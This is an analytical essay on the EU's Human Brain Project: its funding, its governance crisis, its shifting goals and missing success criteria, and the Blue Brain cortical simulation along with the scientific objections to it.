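# The Human Brain Project and the risks of large science projects with unclear goals

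## What the Human Brain Project was

The Human Brain Project (HBP) was a European research programme in neuroscience and computing that ran from October 2013 to September 2023. The European Union paid for most of it. The European Commission's *FET Flagships* (2014) described the goal as "a realistic computer model of the brain by 2023". Nine months after the project started, neuroscientists published an open letter threatening to boycott it. Several hundred eventually signed. In early 2015 the HBP's board dissolved the three-person committee that had run the project, and a mediation panel largely agreed with the critics. From then on the project moved away from simulating a brain and towards building shared tools for brain researchers. It ended without producing the simulation. Its main lasting product is EBRAINS, an online collection of brain atlases, data, models and computing services.

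### The flagship scheme

The HBP was one of the first two "Flagships", a type of project the European Commission proposed in April 2009 as part of its programme for Future and Emerging Technologies (FET). A Flagship was to take on one very large scientific challenge for about ten years, at about €100 million a year. Scientists would set its agenda, whereas industry or national governments set the agenda in the several kinds of big research partnership the Commission already had.

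The Commission was to provide half the money, which would fund a core project run by one consortium with one research plan. National governments and private funders were to provide the other half, which would fund partnering projects. These were separate pieces of research that joined the core project and contributed to its plan. The Commission acknowledged that this second half was only an expectation.

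The Commission's own half was not fully secure either, because EU budget rules did not let it commit ten years of money at once. Instead, the consortium would sign a framework agreement and then apply for a new grant roughly every two years, with outside experts judging each application. Commission officials liked that each round gave the consortium a chance to revise its plan and change some of its partners. In an independent review for the Commission, *FET Flagships Interim Evaluation*, Carrozza, Brogren and colleagues (2017) found the two-year cycle a burden and asked for a longer one. In January 2013, Science|Business' *Two biggest research projects in EU history get €2B go-ahead* (2013) described €1 billion for each winner as guaranteed, but the HBP had won only a starting grant and a good claim to more.

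The competition took two and a half years. The Commission opened it in July 2010, received 21 eligible proposals and gave six of them a year to work out a full plan. A panel of scientists, industrialists and policy advisers judged the six finalists on scientific quality, their plans for carrying out the work, and the likely benefit to Europe. The winners were the Human Brain Project and Graphene, a project on a form of carbon one atom thick. The four losing finalists concerned robot companions, personalised medicine, sensors that need no power supply, and computer models of social systems.

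The Graphene Flagship received the same core grants as the HBP on the same schedule, but its membership was very different. De Touzalin (2017), in *HBP and Graphene Flagships State of Play*, reported that 39% of Graphene's partners came from industry, while two of the HBP's 116 partners were companies.

In September 2014, two months after the open letter, the Commission still called the selection process a success. Carrozza and colleagues were less positive. They wanted future selections to be more open and national authorities to commit themselves before the Commission chose a topic.

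### Leaders, institutions and size

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), founded the project. Since 2005 he had led EPFL's Blue Brain Project, a separate Swiss effort to reconstruct pieces of rodent brain in a computer, and the HBP took its founding idea from that work. He had publicly described the larger ambition of reconstructing a human brain in a July 2009 TED talk, which Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises* revisited ten years later. An executive committee of three ran the HBP until early 2015: Markram; Karlheinz Meier, a physicist at Heidelberg who worked on brain-like computer chips; and Richard Frackowiak, a neurologist at Lausanne's university hospital.

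After they left, scientific leadership passed to Katrin Amunts, who maps the human brain at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a large German research centre. EPFL remained the coordinator, the institution that answers to the Commission for an EU project's grant, for years after the revolt. *HBP Status Update for the BoF* (Ebell, 2016), a presentation by the HBP's executive director, included a plan to transfer that role to a new legal body. The handover took another four years. The new body, the EBRAINS association, was founded in Brussels in 2019. According to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Human Brain Project announces new phase* (2020), it was to replace EPFL as coordinator in the months after June 2020. The association's chief executive, Paweł Świeboda, who had come from the Commission's in-house policy centre, also became the HBP's director general.

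The Human Brain Project's closing report, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, puts its size at more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions in 19 countries. Another 33 organisations were associated members through 76 partnering projects. The numbers varied considerably over the decade. Science|Business counted 87 organisations in 23 countries at the time of the award, and Ebell counted 113 institutions in 24 countries in 2016. De Touzalin's slides put the staff at 856 full-time posts in 2017, which presumably includes engineers, technicians and administrators as well as scientists.

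The HBP divided its work into subprojects. There were thirteen in the first phase, according to CORDIS, the EU's public database of research grants, but Ebell gave the number as twelve in 2016 and later accounts usually do the same. The twelve sort roughly as follows:

- **Data.** Three teams collected measurements: one on the mouse brain, one on the human brain, and one on the brain systems behind perception, memory and thought. The place of this last kind of work in the project was what set off the revolt.
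- **Theory.** One team looked for mathematical descriptions that could tie the measurements together.
- **Computing platforms.** Six teams built tools for other researchers: a catalogue of brain data (neuroinformatics), software for building and running brain models (brain simulation), access to supercomputers, a system for analysing patient records without moving them out of hospitals (medical informatics), chips with circuits modelled on nerve cells (neuromorphic computing), and a link between brain models and real or virtual robots (neurorobotics).
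- **Ethics and management.** One team studied the social and ethical effects of the research, and one ran the project.

Half of the subprojects were meant to build computing tools. The platforms began as fairly independent efforts, as Amunts later admitted to *Nature* in an article that *Scientific American* reprinted as *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. Combining them into EBRAINS took most of the project's second half. For the last phase, the HBP replaced the subprojects with fewer work packages.

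### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Markram starts the Blue Brain Project at EPFL |
| April 2009 | The Commission proposes the flagship scheme |
| July 2010 | The competition for the first Flagships opens |
| January 2013 | The Commission chooses the HBP and Graphene |
| October 2013 | The HBP begins its first 30 months, the "ramp-up phase" |
| 7 July 2014 | Neuroscientists send the open letter to the Commission |
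| February 2015 | The HBP's board votes to dissolve the executive committee |
| March 2015 | The mediation committee reports, and the HBP accepts its recommendations |
| October 2015 | The Commission and the HBP sign the framework agreement for later grants |
| March 2016 | The HBP releases first versions of its six computing platforms |
| 2019 | The EBRAINS association is founded in Brussels |
| April 2020 | The last grant begins |
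| September 2023 | The HBP ends |

The mediation report dates from 2015. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), the expert review that the Commission published after the project closed, mistakenly places it in March 2014, before the letter that led to it. The European Commission (2015) recorded that the HBP's management accepted the report's recommendations on 19 March 2015.

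### The money

Three totals for the HBP are in circulation: €1 billion or somewhat more, €607 million, and €406 million. They measure different things.

The €1 billion was a planned figure, which the European Commission announced in January 2013 in *Graphene and Human Brain Project win largest research excellence award in history* (2013). According to Carrozza and colleagues, €500 million was to come from the Commission and the rest from universities, national programmes and the private sector. Some newspapers gave higher figures. A *Guardian* headline of July 2014, which Mind Matters (2020) quotes, put the HBP alone at €1.2 billion. The European Office of Cyprus' *European Commission has published reports on the ten-year achievements* instead gives €1.2 billion as the combined budget of both Flagships. This total is almost exactly twice €607 million, so it is probably what the two projects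 received in the end.

The €406 million is what the EU paid. It arrived like this:

| Grant | Period | EU money |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp-up phase | October 2013 to March 2016 | €54 million |
| First core grant | April 2016 to March 2018 | €89 million |
| Second core grant | April 2018 to March 2020 | €88 million |
| Third core grant | April 2020 to September 2023 | €150 million |
| Computing grant (ICEI) | awarded January 2018 | €25 million |
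| **Total** | | **€406 million** |

The first four rows add up to €381 million, €25 million less than the EU figure of €406 million. The difference is a separate grant called ICEI (Interactive Computing E-Infrastructure). Five supercomputing centres in Switzerland, Germany, Spain, Italy and France used it to set up shared computing and data storage for brain researchers. CORDIS lists it under research infrastructures, so it is easy to miss when adding up the core grants.

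*Nature* also misreported the HBP's funding in November 2015, in an article that Scientific American reprinted as *Troubled Billion-Euro Brain Project Secures Another 3 Years' Funding*. It said the HBP would get at least €89 million a year for three years, but the €89 million was the total for two years. The HBP was receiving about €45 million a year from the EU at that stage, twice its annual income in the ramp-up phase and a little under the €50 million a year in the original plan.

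Pipa and colleagues call the €607 million EU funding. The Human Brain Project's closing report says the figure includes partner contributions, and a background note in the European Office of Cyprus' *Final Human Brain Project Summit* gives the EU's share as €406 million. The grants total €406 million, which confirms the HBP's version. The other €201 million came from partners, and some of it was probably in kind. For instance, the supercomputing centres were to match the ICEI grant with €25 million worth of their own resources.

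The Commission delivered about four-fifths of its planned €500 million, and the partners about two-fifths of theirs. The partners therefore accounted for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall from the planned €1 billion. The Commission had expected their money but never secured it. In early 2017, Carrozza and colleagues wrote that tying national and private research money to the Flagships was "proving to be more difficult than expected". These totals exclude the €38 million that the Commission granted in January 2024 to develop EBRAINS further until 2026.

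### Two terms

A **success criterion** is a test, stated before the work starts, that lets supporters and critics agree on whether a project has met its goal. The Apollo programme's criterion was to land a man on the Moon and bring him back safely before the end of the 1960s.

Funders also use key performance indicators (KPIs), which are counts or rates for tracking a project while it runs. The Commission's suggestions for the Flagships included publications, patents, doctoral students and new companies. These help show whether people are busy, but a project can beat all these targets and be no nearer to its goal.

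A field is **preparadigmatic** when its researchers do not yet share a theory, a set of standard methods or a view of what would count as a solution. The idea comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. One of his examples was the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were nearly as many theories of electricity as leading experimenters. Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, describe their field this way. Success criteria are hard to write in such a field because researchers who disagree about what a solution looks like will also disagree about how to test for one.

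## What the project promised and why no test of success was agreed

Between 2009 and 2013, Henry Markram and his partners set out their goal in at least six public texts. In that time, the goal changed from simulating a human brain to building a set of computing tools for brain researchers. Most of the texts gave no way to tell whether the project had reached its goal.

### From the TED talk to the grant

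In his TED talk *A brain in a supercomputer*, Markram (2009) described the mission of the Blue Brain Project, then four years old, as building "a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain". He gave three reasons: people need to understand the brain to get along in society, scientists cannot keep experimenting on animals forever, and two billion people have mental disorders that doctors treat with drugs found largely by trial and error. He told the audience, "We can do it within 10 years," and said that if it worked, he would send TED a hologram to talk to them.

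The hologram was presumably a joke, but it was the only sign of success he offered, and it implied a simulated brain that could hold a conversation. Markram later disowned that idea. According to *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019), an article marking the talk's tenth anniversary, he wanted a test bed where scientists could try out hypotheses without using an animal, and had never meant the simulation to do much of anything. The TED audience could have recognised a talking brain, but it is much less clear how they would have known that a test bed was finished.

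The consortium's October 2010 entry for the flagship competition was more careful. In it, the Human Brain Project's main goal was to "pave the way to simulating the complete human brain", which promises less than running the simulation. The entry also contains the best attempt at a success criterion in any of these texts. The "litmus test for success" was to compare the models' emergent properties (behaviour that arises from the parts working together rather than being programmed in) with existing experimental data. Later, the researchers would connect the models to robots and compare the robots' memory, adaptability and intelligence with animal and human benchmarks. An early breakthrough would be a model that could find its way around obstacles or remember where a reward was.

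An outsider could have scored a robot's performance in a maze. But the consortium did not say how close a match it needed, which data would count, or when the robots had to pass. The benchmarks were also supposed to come from behavioural and cognitive neuroscientists, but the HBP's leaders removed cognitive neuroscience from the core project in 2014.

In its pitch for the finalists' planning year, 2011–2012, still available on CORDIS, the team promised to revolutionise information technology, medicine and society, and added, "This is all possible." The team said the benefits would be huge "even before the HBP achieves its final goals", but did not define those goals.

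In June 2012, while the competition was still open, Markram (2012) wrote in *Scientific American* that scientists could be running the first simulations of the human brain by the end of the decade. An accompanying chart, based on one in *Nature*, gave 2014 for a complete rodent brain and 2023 for a complete human one. The article is confusing about how detailed the human simulation would be. Markram wrote that researchers would eventually have a model accurate "from the whole brain down to the level of molecules", but a few pages later he explained that a simulation at the level of cells would need a computer a thousand times faster than those of 2012, and that even this computer could not simulate the molecules. Two years later, Science|Business' *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* still described the HBP as a ten-year attempt to model the brain down to individual molecules.

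The article includes two tests, but Markram gave no date for either. One, which he again called the litmus test, was to connect the virtual brain to a virtual body in a realistic virtual environment. Only then could researchers teach it skills and judge whether it was intelligent. The other test was more exact. Very young babies have some grasp of the numbers one, two and three but not higher ones, so a model of a newborn's brain would have to show the same ability and the same limit. This is a good test because a model could fail it either by lacking the ability or by exceeding the limit.

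The rodent brain was the first item due on the chart. In 2015 the Blue Brain Project published a simulation of about 30,000 rat neurons. Markram had said a whole rat brain has 200 million, so the simulation covered roughly one neuron in 7,000. (The 2019 article gives the share as 0.15%, ten times too high.) Missing the date had no formal consequences for the HBP, because the grant it had signed by then did not list a rodent brain among its strategic goals.

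The consortium submitted its full proposal in October 2012. Ciencia en Canoa (2013), a blog, preserved the summary from the HBP's website. The stated goal was "a completely new ICT infrastructure" (information and communication technology) that would help scientists everywhere to understand the brain and its diseases "and ultimately to emulate its computational capabilities". The project would first build the six computing platforms, have them ready for internal testing within 18 months and open them to other researchers within 30. It would then spend a growing share of its budget on outside groups who wanted to use them. Brain simulation had become one of the six platforms. In another 2012 summary, quoted in the project's closing report, the consortium wrote of laying "the technical foundations for a new model of ICT-based brain research" and did not mention simulation. The Commission therefore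 received a plan for infrastructure in the same year that magazine readers saw a date for a complete human brain.

According to CORDIS's summary, the 2013 grant kept the phrase about emulating the brain's computational capabilities. The phrase is odd because a chip that recognised patterns on very little power could arguably satisfy it without reproducing any part of a brain, while a faithful simulation that ran too slowly to be useful would not. For the first phase, the HBP committed to more ordinary goals: first versions of the platforms, a community of users, an institute for theoretical neuroscience, and pilot projects to demonstrate the platforms' scientific value.

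| Text | What would count as done | By when | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED talk, July 2009 | A "realistic" model of the human brain | 2019 | Nobody named |
| Competition entry, October 2010 | Models that match experimental data, and robots that match animal and human benchmarks | No date | Partly outsiders, through the benchmarks |
| Pitch, 2011 | "Final goals", undefined | No date | Nobody named |
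| Magazine article, June 2012 | A complete human brain | 2023 | Nobody named |
| | A virtual brain that acts through a virtual body | No date | Nobody named |
| Full proposal, October 2012 | Six platforms open to outside researchers | Month 30 | Anyone who tried to use them |
| | Emulating the brain's capabilities | "Ultimately" | Nobody named |
| First grant, 2013 | First platforms, users, pilot projects | End of the ramp-up phase | The Commission's reviewers |

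Of the project's promises, only the platforms had a defined outcome, a date and an easy way for outsiders to check delivery. The HBP opened them in March 2016, 30 months after it started and a year after the revolt removed its leaders. It therefore met its clearest public deadline, but opening the platforms on time did not show that they were useful.

### The contest

The finalists in the Flagship competition had good reasons to promise a lot. According to Swissinfo's *Probing the secrets of the brain*, a Flagship had to be "large-scale, visionary, scientifically grounded, politically supported and financially solid", with the potential to solve some of society's biggest problems. FLAG-ERA's *FLAG ERA JTC 2017 HBP* (2017) dates the shortlist of six to March 2011. For a while the Commission had not decided how many would win, and there was talk of three. EPFL had two chances, since it led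 the HBP and co-led Guardian Angels, a project on sensors that need no power supply, with its sister institute in Zurich.

EPFL's *HBP Summit Showcases Successes of Year One* reports that there were 25 evaluators. They had to compare proposals for a new material, robot companions and a simulated brain, and no scientific test applies to all three. They could compare ambition and likely benefit to society, and the HBP's entry had broad appeal on both. It offered new supercomputers, drug trials on simulated patients, less animal testing, and intelligent robots to work as "domestic helpers, carers, and butlers". A team that proposed to explain one circuit in the mouse brain would have had a clear test of success, but its project would probably have looked small by comparison.

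Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist, had coordinated the biology in a series of earlier EU projects and took part in the HBP's ramp-up phase. In *Flagship Afterthoughts*, Frégnac (2023) wrote that most participants were convinced from the start that a full simulation was unlikely within ten years. The Flagships were "blue-sky" projects, at the edge of what is feasible, and he thought most people saw delivering what they had promised as "probably" not mandatory. A vague slogan such as "building a digital brain" also helped, because it had several interpretations that officials could hide behind if the project missed its first goals.

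Frégnac offers no survey to support his claim about his colleagues, and he had been a public critic of the HBP since 2014. Still, he knew many of the people involved, and it would be surprising if hundreds of neuroscientists had believed in the 2023 date. If he is right, the participants and the public had different ideas of what the EU was paying for, and the participants had little reason to ask for a strict test because they expected the project to fail it.

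Frégnac also claims that the contract Markram and EPFL finally agreed with the Commission differed considerably from the proposal that won the contest, with more weight given to databases and supercomputing and information technology put ahead of basic brain science. He thinks the negotiators made these changes mostly to suit the Commission's computing directorate, which was providing most of the money. Restrictions on experiments with monkeys soon followed, without the unanimous consent of the project's scientific directors.

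The public summaries show the same shift but suggest that most of it happened earlier. The proposal of October 2012 already put the platforms first, three months before the HBP won, and the grant summary of 2013 repeats much of its wording. This fits better with Frégnac's (2021) account in *How Blue is the Sky?*, in which Markram and Karlheinz Meier strengthened the computing side during the last stage of the competition. They had good reason to do so, because the flagship scheme belonged to a programme for research in information technology, and a project mainly about neuroscience would have been an awkward fit.

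Katrin Amunts, who led the project's science after the revolt, maintained in the 2019 article that the consortium had proposed a research infrastructure from the outset. She is right, because the first sentence of the 2010 entry is about building "the informatics, modeling and supercomputing technologies needed to simulate and understand the human brain". But in 2010 the technology was a means of simulating the brain. By late 2012 it was a goal in its own right, and a neuroscientist who had supported the earlier version could fairly feel that the project had changed.

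Frégnac recalls that Markram and the theoreticians fell out in 2011 while they were writing the research plan. Germany's Bernstein centres, a national network for computational neuroscience, and the United Kingdom's Gatsby centre had been potential partners but withdrew just before the grant began. Their researchers build and test mathematical models of the brain, so the HBP lost some of the people most likely to ask what its own models had to explain.

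### Four goals and four tests

The texts contain four main goals, each of which needs its own test: to simulate the brain, understand it, treat its diseases, and build a data and computing platform.

The natural test of a brain simulation is whether it behaves like real tissue, but someone has to choose the level of detail and the measurements. Frégnac describes a proposal by the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Michael Buice, based on Alan Turing's imitation game. An expert looks at recordings from a real brain and a simulated one and tries to tell which is which. Frégnac worries that a model could pass without having the right mechanism, because a real neuron can produce the same train of electrical pulses through many combinations of excitation and inhibition.

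The HBP did plan to check its models. In *Brain in the Shell*, Haueis and Slaby studied the project's 2013 vision document and its 2014 text for the framework agreement, and found proposals to compare models with brain atlases, scans and behaviour. However, the project intended to collect only limited new experimental data, and Haueis and Slaby thought it unlikely that every experiment on a virtual brain would have a laboratory counterpart to check it against.

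If the goal was to understand the brain, the test would be an explanation that neuroscientists did not have before, preferably one that predicts the result of a new experiment. A simulation might not provide one. In the 2019 article, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay said that before a simulation "you had a brain in a skull" and "now you'd have a brain in a computer". Neuroscientists would have to judge whether the test had been met, and they disagree about what an explanation of the brain should look like.

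Clinical trials already test whether treatments for brain disease help patients, and drug regulators examine the results. But the HBP did not commit to a specific improvement for any particular group of patients. The 2010 entry proposed to study 560 brain disorders as one connected system and to build models of Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, schizophrenia and depression. Markram's article mentioned 180 million Europeans with brain diseases, but set no target for treating them.

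The test of a platform is whether researchers outside the project use it and get results they could not have got otherwise. Funders can measure use quite easily, but results are harder to measure. When the project started, *The Human Brain Project has begun*, published by Cineca, an Italian supercomputing centre in the consortium, said that success would also depend largely on how well the six platforms exchanged their results.

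A project can achieve any one of these goals and fail at the rest. Markram had complained in 2009 that psychiatric drugs came from trial and error, which means doctors were treating diseases they did not understand. EBRAINS is a working platform, but nobody has used it to simulate a whole human brain in cellular detail.

The proposals linked the four goals in sequence. The platforms would make simulation possible, simulation would bring understanding, and understanding would lead to treatments and better computers. If each step led to the next, progress on the first would count as progress on all of them. But the plan assumed that detailed simulation would lead to understanding, which was the claim critics disputed most.

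Having several goals also let the HBP emphasise whichever one suited the occasion. EANpages reported that one of its most important goals at its opening summit in October 2013 was "ultimately to build a virtual brain in a super-computer". In July 2014 the HBP replied to the open letter that its "fundamental objective" was to serve the neuroscience, medical and computing communities, as quoted in New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*. Two months later, announcements of the next summit again named "a simulation on the scale of the human brain" as the ultimate goal. Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan* reported that the goal had become "more and more diffuse" as the project developed.

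The Commission could have settled the project's scope but chose not to. Robert Madelin, who ran the department responsible for the Flagships, replied to the protest in July 2014, as Science|Business reported: "The exact scope of the project is a matter for the project itself." This meant that the same people were defining the goal and working towards it. Madelin did promise that independent experts would review how the HBP was run. But outside reviewers could not easily make up for the lack of an independently set goal, because the Commission often replaced them between phases while the HBP revised its objectives. Frégnac blames these changes for the lack of a common scoring scheme from start to finish.

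### The Blue Brain Project and the HBP

Alain Destexhe, a founding member of the HBP, thinks much of this criticism is aimed at the wrong project. Responding to a documentary film about Markram, he argued in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain* (Destexhe, 2021) that simulating the entire human brain cell by cell was the Blue Brain Project's goal and never the HBP's. The HBP's ten-year plan did propose a detailed simulation, but he estimated that this took up perhaps 10% of the money and effort. He summarized the HBP's stated goal as using information technology to better understand the brain and its diseases.

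Destexhe's other correction is that the HBP grew out of a line of European projects (SenseMaker, FACETS and BrainScaleS) as well as Markram's original idea, though he doubts that it would have existed without Markram. Destexhe, Meier, Frégnac and others had worked in these earlier projects, whose research groups took principles from experiments, turned them into equations, and built the equations into brain-like chips. Nearly all of the groups joined the HBP and carried on with much the same research. Destexhe says their work received more of the budget than Markram's and attracted hardly any criticism.

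The Blue Brain Project made the TED promise four years before the HBP began, so it would be wrong to say that the HBP failed in July 2019. Most HBP scientists were working on something other than Markram's simulation.

Destexhe goes too far, though, when he blames the media and careless readers for the confusion. In September 2014, EPFL and Heidelberg University (*Human Brain Project to Hold Annual Summit at Universität Heidelberg*) both named a human-scale simulation as the ultimate goal. All three members of the executive committee worked at these two institutions. The Commission also advertised a realistic computer model of the brain by 2023. The phrase "on the scale of the human brain" need not mean every cell, but few readers would have noticed the difference. Destexhe writes that the HBP later "abandoned" simulation at cellular resolution, which it could only do if it had once intended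 it.

The goal later became hard to find in either project. In its *FAQ*, the Swiss Blue Brain Project describes its purpose as developing the methods and software needed to simulate "the brain", starting with the mouse. Markram said in 2020 that the human brain was not yet on the project's roadmap.

### The simulation as a target

Markram made that remark in an interview with Ruairi Mackenzie, *The Markram Interviews Part Three*, in which he also gave the fullest defence of the original promise. When Mackenzie asked whether he had failed, Markram replied that his public claims were "more vision statements of what we would like to do", whereas the grants set out scientific milestones, how detailed the reconstructions would be and how the team would test them. He added that independent scientists regularly checked the Blue Brain Project's progress. He argued that nobody starting a big science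 project knows all the obstacles, but that a timeline forces people to work out what it would take to reach the goal.

On this view, the simulation was a target, and much of its value lay in the technology people would build while trying to reach it. The 2010 entry already made this argument when it predicted that simulating a brain would force "rapid and radical innovations" in supercomputing, and the 2011 pitch promised benefits before the final goals were reached. Setting a demanding target is also a reasonable way to organise research, because it can get chip designers, programmers and biologists to work on the same problem when they otherwise would not.

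It is hard to find a result that would have counted against the project. A missed deadline would not have, because the date was only a vision, and neither would delay, since there was always an outside cause. In his 2012 article, Markram made success conditional on funding. In Live Science's *5 Questions for the Man Who Plans to Build a Brain*, he said the pace would depend on how fast the team could integrate existing data, how many gaps it could fill by prediction, how long the missing experiments took, how good the software was, and how much computing power the team could afford. In 2019 he blamed "political resistance", and in 2020 he told Mackenzie that neuroscientists had been slower to share data than he had hoped. Some of these explanations may well be true, but with so many available, the project could fall behind by any amount without casting doubt on the method.

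Frégnac noted that the ten-year period worked in a similar way. It was too short for the stated ambition, which gave the founders an easy way out if money or cooperation ran short. He also acknowledged that it was long enough for new technology to appear and for the project to adapt to it.

The claim about technology is easier to test. It would look weak if the technology was coming anyway, if the target led engineers to build the wrong things, or if a project that aimed only to build tools would have done as well. There is some evidence for the first two. In 2012 Markram wrote that teams around the world were already racing to build computers of the size he needed, and that the HBP would adapt one of them for brain simulation. Work on the brain-like chips also began well before the HBP existed, in the European projects that Destexhe describes.

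The second point comes from the HBP's closing report. The 2010 entry had made a giant supercomputer one of the project's main aims. When the HBP gave brain researchers easier access to supercomputers in 2016, it "quickly became clear" that very large machines were not their critical need. They needed data storage and cloud services, closely connected to supercomputers they could use interactively. For most users, then, the simulation was a poor guide to what to build. Nobody has made the third comparison, which would require a similar project without the simulation.

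Markram's point about the grants is stronger than his point about visions, because milestones with outside reviewers are far easier to check than a TED talk. But he also told Mackenzie that his team amends the Blue Brain Project's plan when circumstances change, and that reviewers then assess the new version. Amending the plan is sensible, since research plans rarely last ten years. However, the reviews then show only whether the team is keeping to its current plan, not whether the whole approach is working.

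The consortium could have included a test in its plan that the model might fail. For the rodent brain in the 2012 chart, it could have fixed the level of detail and listed in advance the recordings and behaviour that the model had to reproduce. Work on a human brain would then have had to wait until the model passed. The Commission renewed the HBP's funding roughly every two years, so it would have had several chances to enforce this rule.

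## How the brain was to be simulated, and the scientific objections

Markram's method was bottom-up reconstruction. Researchers measure individual brain cells and the connections between them, build a computer model from those details, and run it to see what it does. They do not need a theory of what the tissue is for. A top-down modeller starts with something the brain does, such as recognising a face, and looks for a mechanism that could do it.

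The Blue Brain Project published its fullest test of the method in October 2015, after ten years of work and some months after Markram lost control of the HBP. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller et al., 2015) described a model of a small piece of rat cortex, the outer layer of the brain. The piece was about two millimetres tall and less than half a millimetre wide, with about 31,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, or roughly 2.8 million for every neuron in the model. Markram's part of the HBP took the same approach, so Blue Brain's model is the best evidence on whether the HBP's founding idea could work.

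### Building the model

The team first recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in brain slices from two-week-old rats and filled them with a stain that shows a cell's shape. Only 2,052 stained well enough to classify, and the team traced 1,009 of these in three dimensions. They sorted the neurons into 55 types by their shape and their layer of the cortex. They had no tracings for three rare types, so they used cells of the same shape from a neighbouring layer. They left out two other types because the stains were too poor.

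Slicing a brain cuts off many of its neurons' branches, so the team used software to regrow the missing ends. They also made copies of each traced cell with slightly different branch angles and lengths, because real neurons of the same type are never identical.

Neurons also differ in how they fire. The team injected steps of current into more than 3,900 cells and found 11 firing patterns. Some cells fired steadily, while others slowed down, stuttered or started late. Cells of most shapes showed several patterns, and the combinations of shape and pattern gave 207 types.

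The next job was to make the traced cells fire like the recorded ones. A neuron's voltage depends on currents that flow through ion channels, tiny pores in its membrane. In equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, the current through each kind of channel equals the channel's conductance (how easily current passes) multiplied by the gap between the cell's voltage and the voltage at which that current would stop. The team used 13 kinds of channel but did not know how densely each kind covered each part of a cell, so they used a program to search for the densities that best reproduced the height, width and frequency of the recorded voltage spikes. They then copied the densities into other cells, tested these cells with currents they had not used in the fitting, and kept about 40% of them.

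To decide how many cells to include, the team counted neurons in tissue from six animals and found about 109,000 per cubic millimetre. Earlier studies had found between 40,000 and 80,000. About 87% of the neurons were excitatory, meaning they make the cells they connect to more likely to fire, and 13% were inhibitory, with the opposite effect. Software then gave each simulated cell a random position in its layer and a shape that suited its depth.

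Nobody had a wiring diagram of this tissue, so the team derived one. Wherever one cell's axon (its output fibre) passed close to another cell's dendrite (an input branch), they marked a possible synapse, the contact through which one neuron signals to another. This produced about 640 million candidates, far more than real tissue contains. They deleted about 94% of them, partly at random and partly by rule. One rule removed connections with very few contacts, because two connected neurons usually touch at several points. The team stopped when the spacing of synapses along the axons and the share of connected cells matched measurements. That left 37 million synapses, forming about 8 million connections between cells.

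Each synapse also needed a strength and a rule for how its effect changes when the sending cell fires several times in a row. The 207 cell types could form 27,625 kinds of connection, and experimenters had measured only a small number. The team filled in the others with general rules, such as assuming that connections between pyramidal cells, the main excitatory type, always weaken with repeated firing. If no other rule covered a connection, they assumed it behaved like the most common kind. For missing strengths, they used the average for a broad group, such as all connections from excitatory to inhibitory cells.

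| Feature | What the team or earlier researchers measured | What the team inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cell shapes | 1,009 traced neurons | Regrown branches and varied copies |
| Firing | Responses of about 3,900 neurons | The density of ion channels in each model cell |
| Number of cells | Cell counts and layer thicknesses in six animals | The position of each cell |
| Wiring | Spacing of synapses, and details for some pairs of cell types | The location of all 37 million synapses |
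| Synapse behaviour | Recordings from a few kinds of connection | The other kinds, from rules and averages |

When the team first put published synapse strengths into the model, the cells responded too weakly. The team concluded that the original experiments had underestimated the strengths, a known problem with the recording technique, and raised the excitatory values about threefold and the inhibitory ones about twofold until the responses matched. This was a reasonable correction, since other researchers had suspected errors of a similar size. But it means the claim in the paper's summary to have reproduced experiments "without parameter tuning" applies only to the later tests of the whole network.

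### What the simulation reproduced

For the first of those tests, the team joined seven copies of the circuit into a virtual brain slice of about 140,000 neurons and ran it on a supercomputer. Laboratories usually keep brain slices in fluid with about twice as much calcium as a living brain has, and calcium affects how readily synapses release their chemical signals. With calcium at the laboratory level, the virtual neurons fired together in bursts about once a second, as neurons do in real slices. When the team lowered the calcium, the bursts stopped and the neurons fired irregularly.

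They then tried the same change on real slices and saw the same switch. This is the paper's best result, because the experiment came after the simulation and could have contradicted it.

The team also compared the model with published experiments on living animals, without adjusting it to fit them. In one, researchers had moved a single whisker of an anaesthetised rat and recorded the response in its cortex. The team imitated this with a pulse in 60 of the fibres that bring signals from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. As in the rats, most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds and inhibitory cells usually fired first, though fewer cells reduced their firing in the model. The model also reproduced precisely timed sequences of three spikes. Like real cortex, it had some neurons that fired in step with the neurons around them and others that did not, though the first group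 was somewhat larger in the model.

These matches are impressive for a model built mostly from data on slices of immature rat brain. But they appeared only when the team ran the model close to the switch between synchronised and irregular firing, at a calcium concentration of about 1.25 millimoles per litre. The team's paper gives the normal level in living brains as 0.9 to 1.1, rising to 1.2 or 1.3 as an animal falls asleep. At 1.0, the three-spike sequences disappeared. So the team chose the conditions in which the model worked best, although they did not tune it to each experiment.

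The model also left out all connections from the rest of the brain except the fibres from the thalamus. The team estimated that cells outside the circuit should have formed 80% of the synapses on its neurons. They suspected that the missing connections were one reason the model could not produce the slow alternation between active and quiet periods seen in living cortex.

### What the critics said

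The most common scientific objection to the HBP was that it came too early. Peter Dayan, who directed the computational neuroscience unit at University College London, called a larger simulation of the human brain "radically premature" in July 2014, according to PBS's *Scientists Say European Human Brain Project is Doomed to Failure*. In The Scientist's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott Brain Project*, he called it "crazy" to think neuroscientists knew enough about the brain to know what to simulate. Edvard Moser, who shared a 2014 Nobel Prize for brain research, similarly argued in Nautilus' *The Big Problem with Big Science Ventures* that a simulation has to start from a hypothesis about how the brain works. In the same article, Christof Koch of the Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, noted that neuroscientists lack a complete model even of *C. elegans*, a worm with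 302 neurons.

Moser's point matters because every simulation leaves something out, and judging which omissions are safe requires a hypothesis. The 2015 model had no glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), no direct electrical links between neurons, and none of the chemicals that shift whole networks between states such as sleep and alertness. Markram and colleagues acknowledged these omissions but had no theory for judging which ones mattered.

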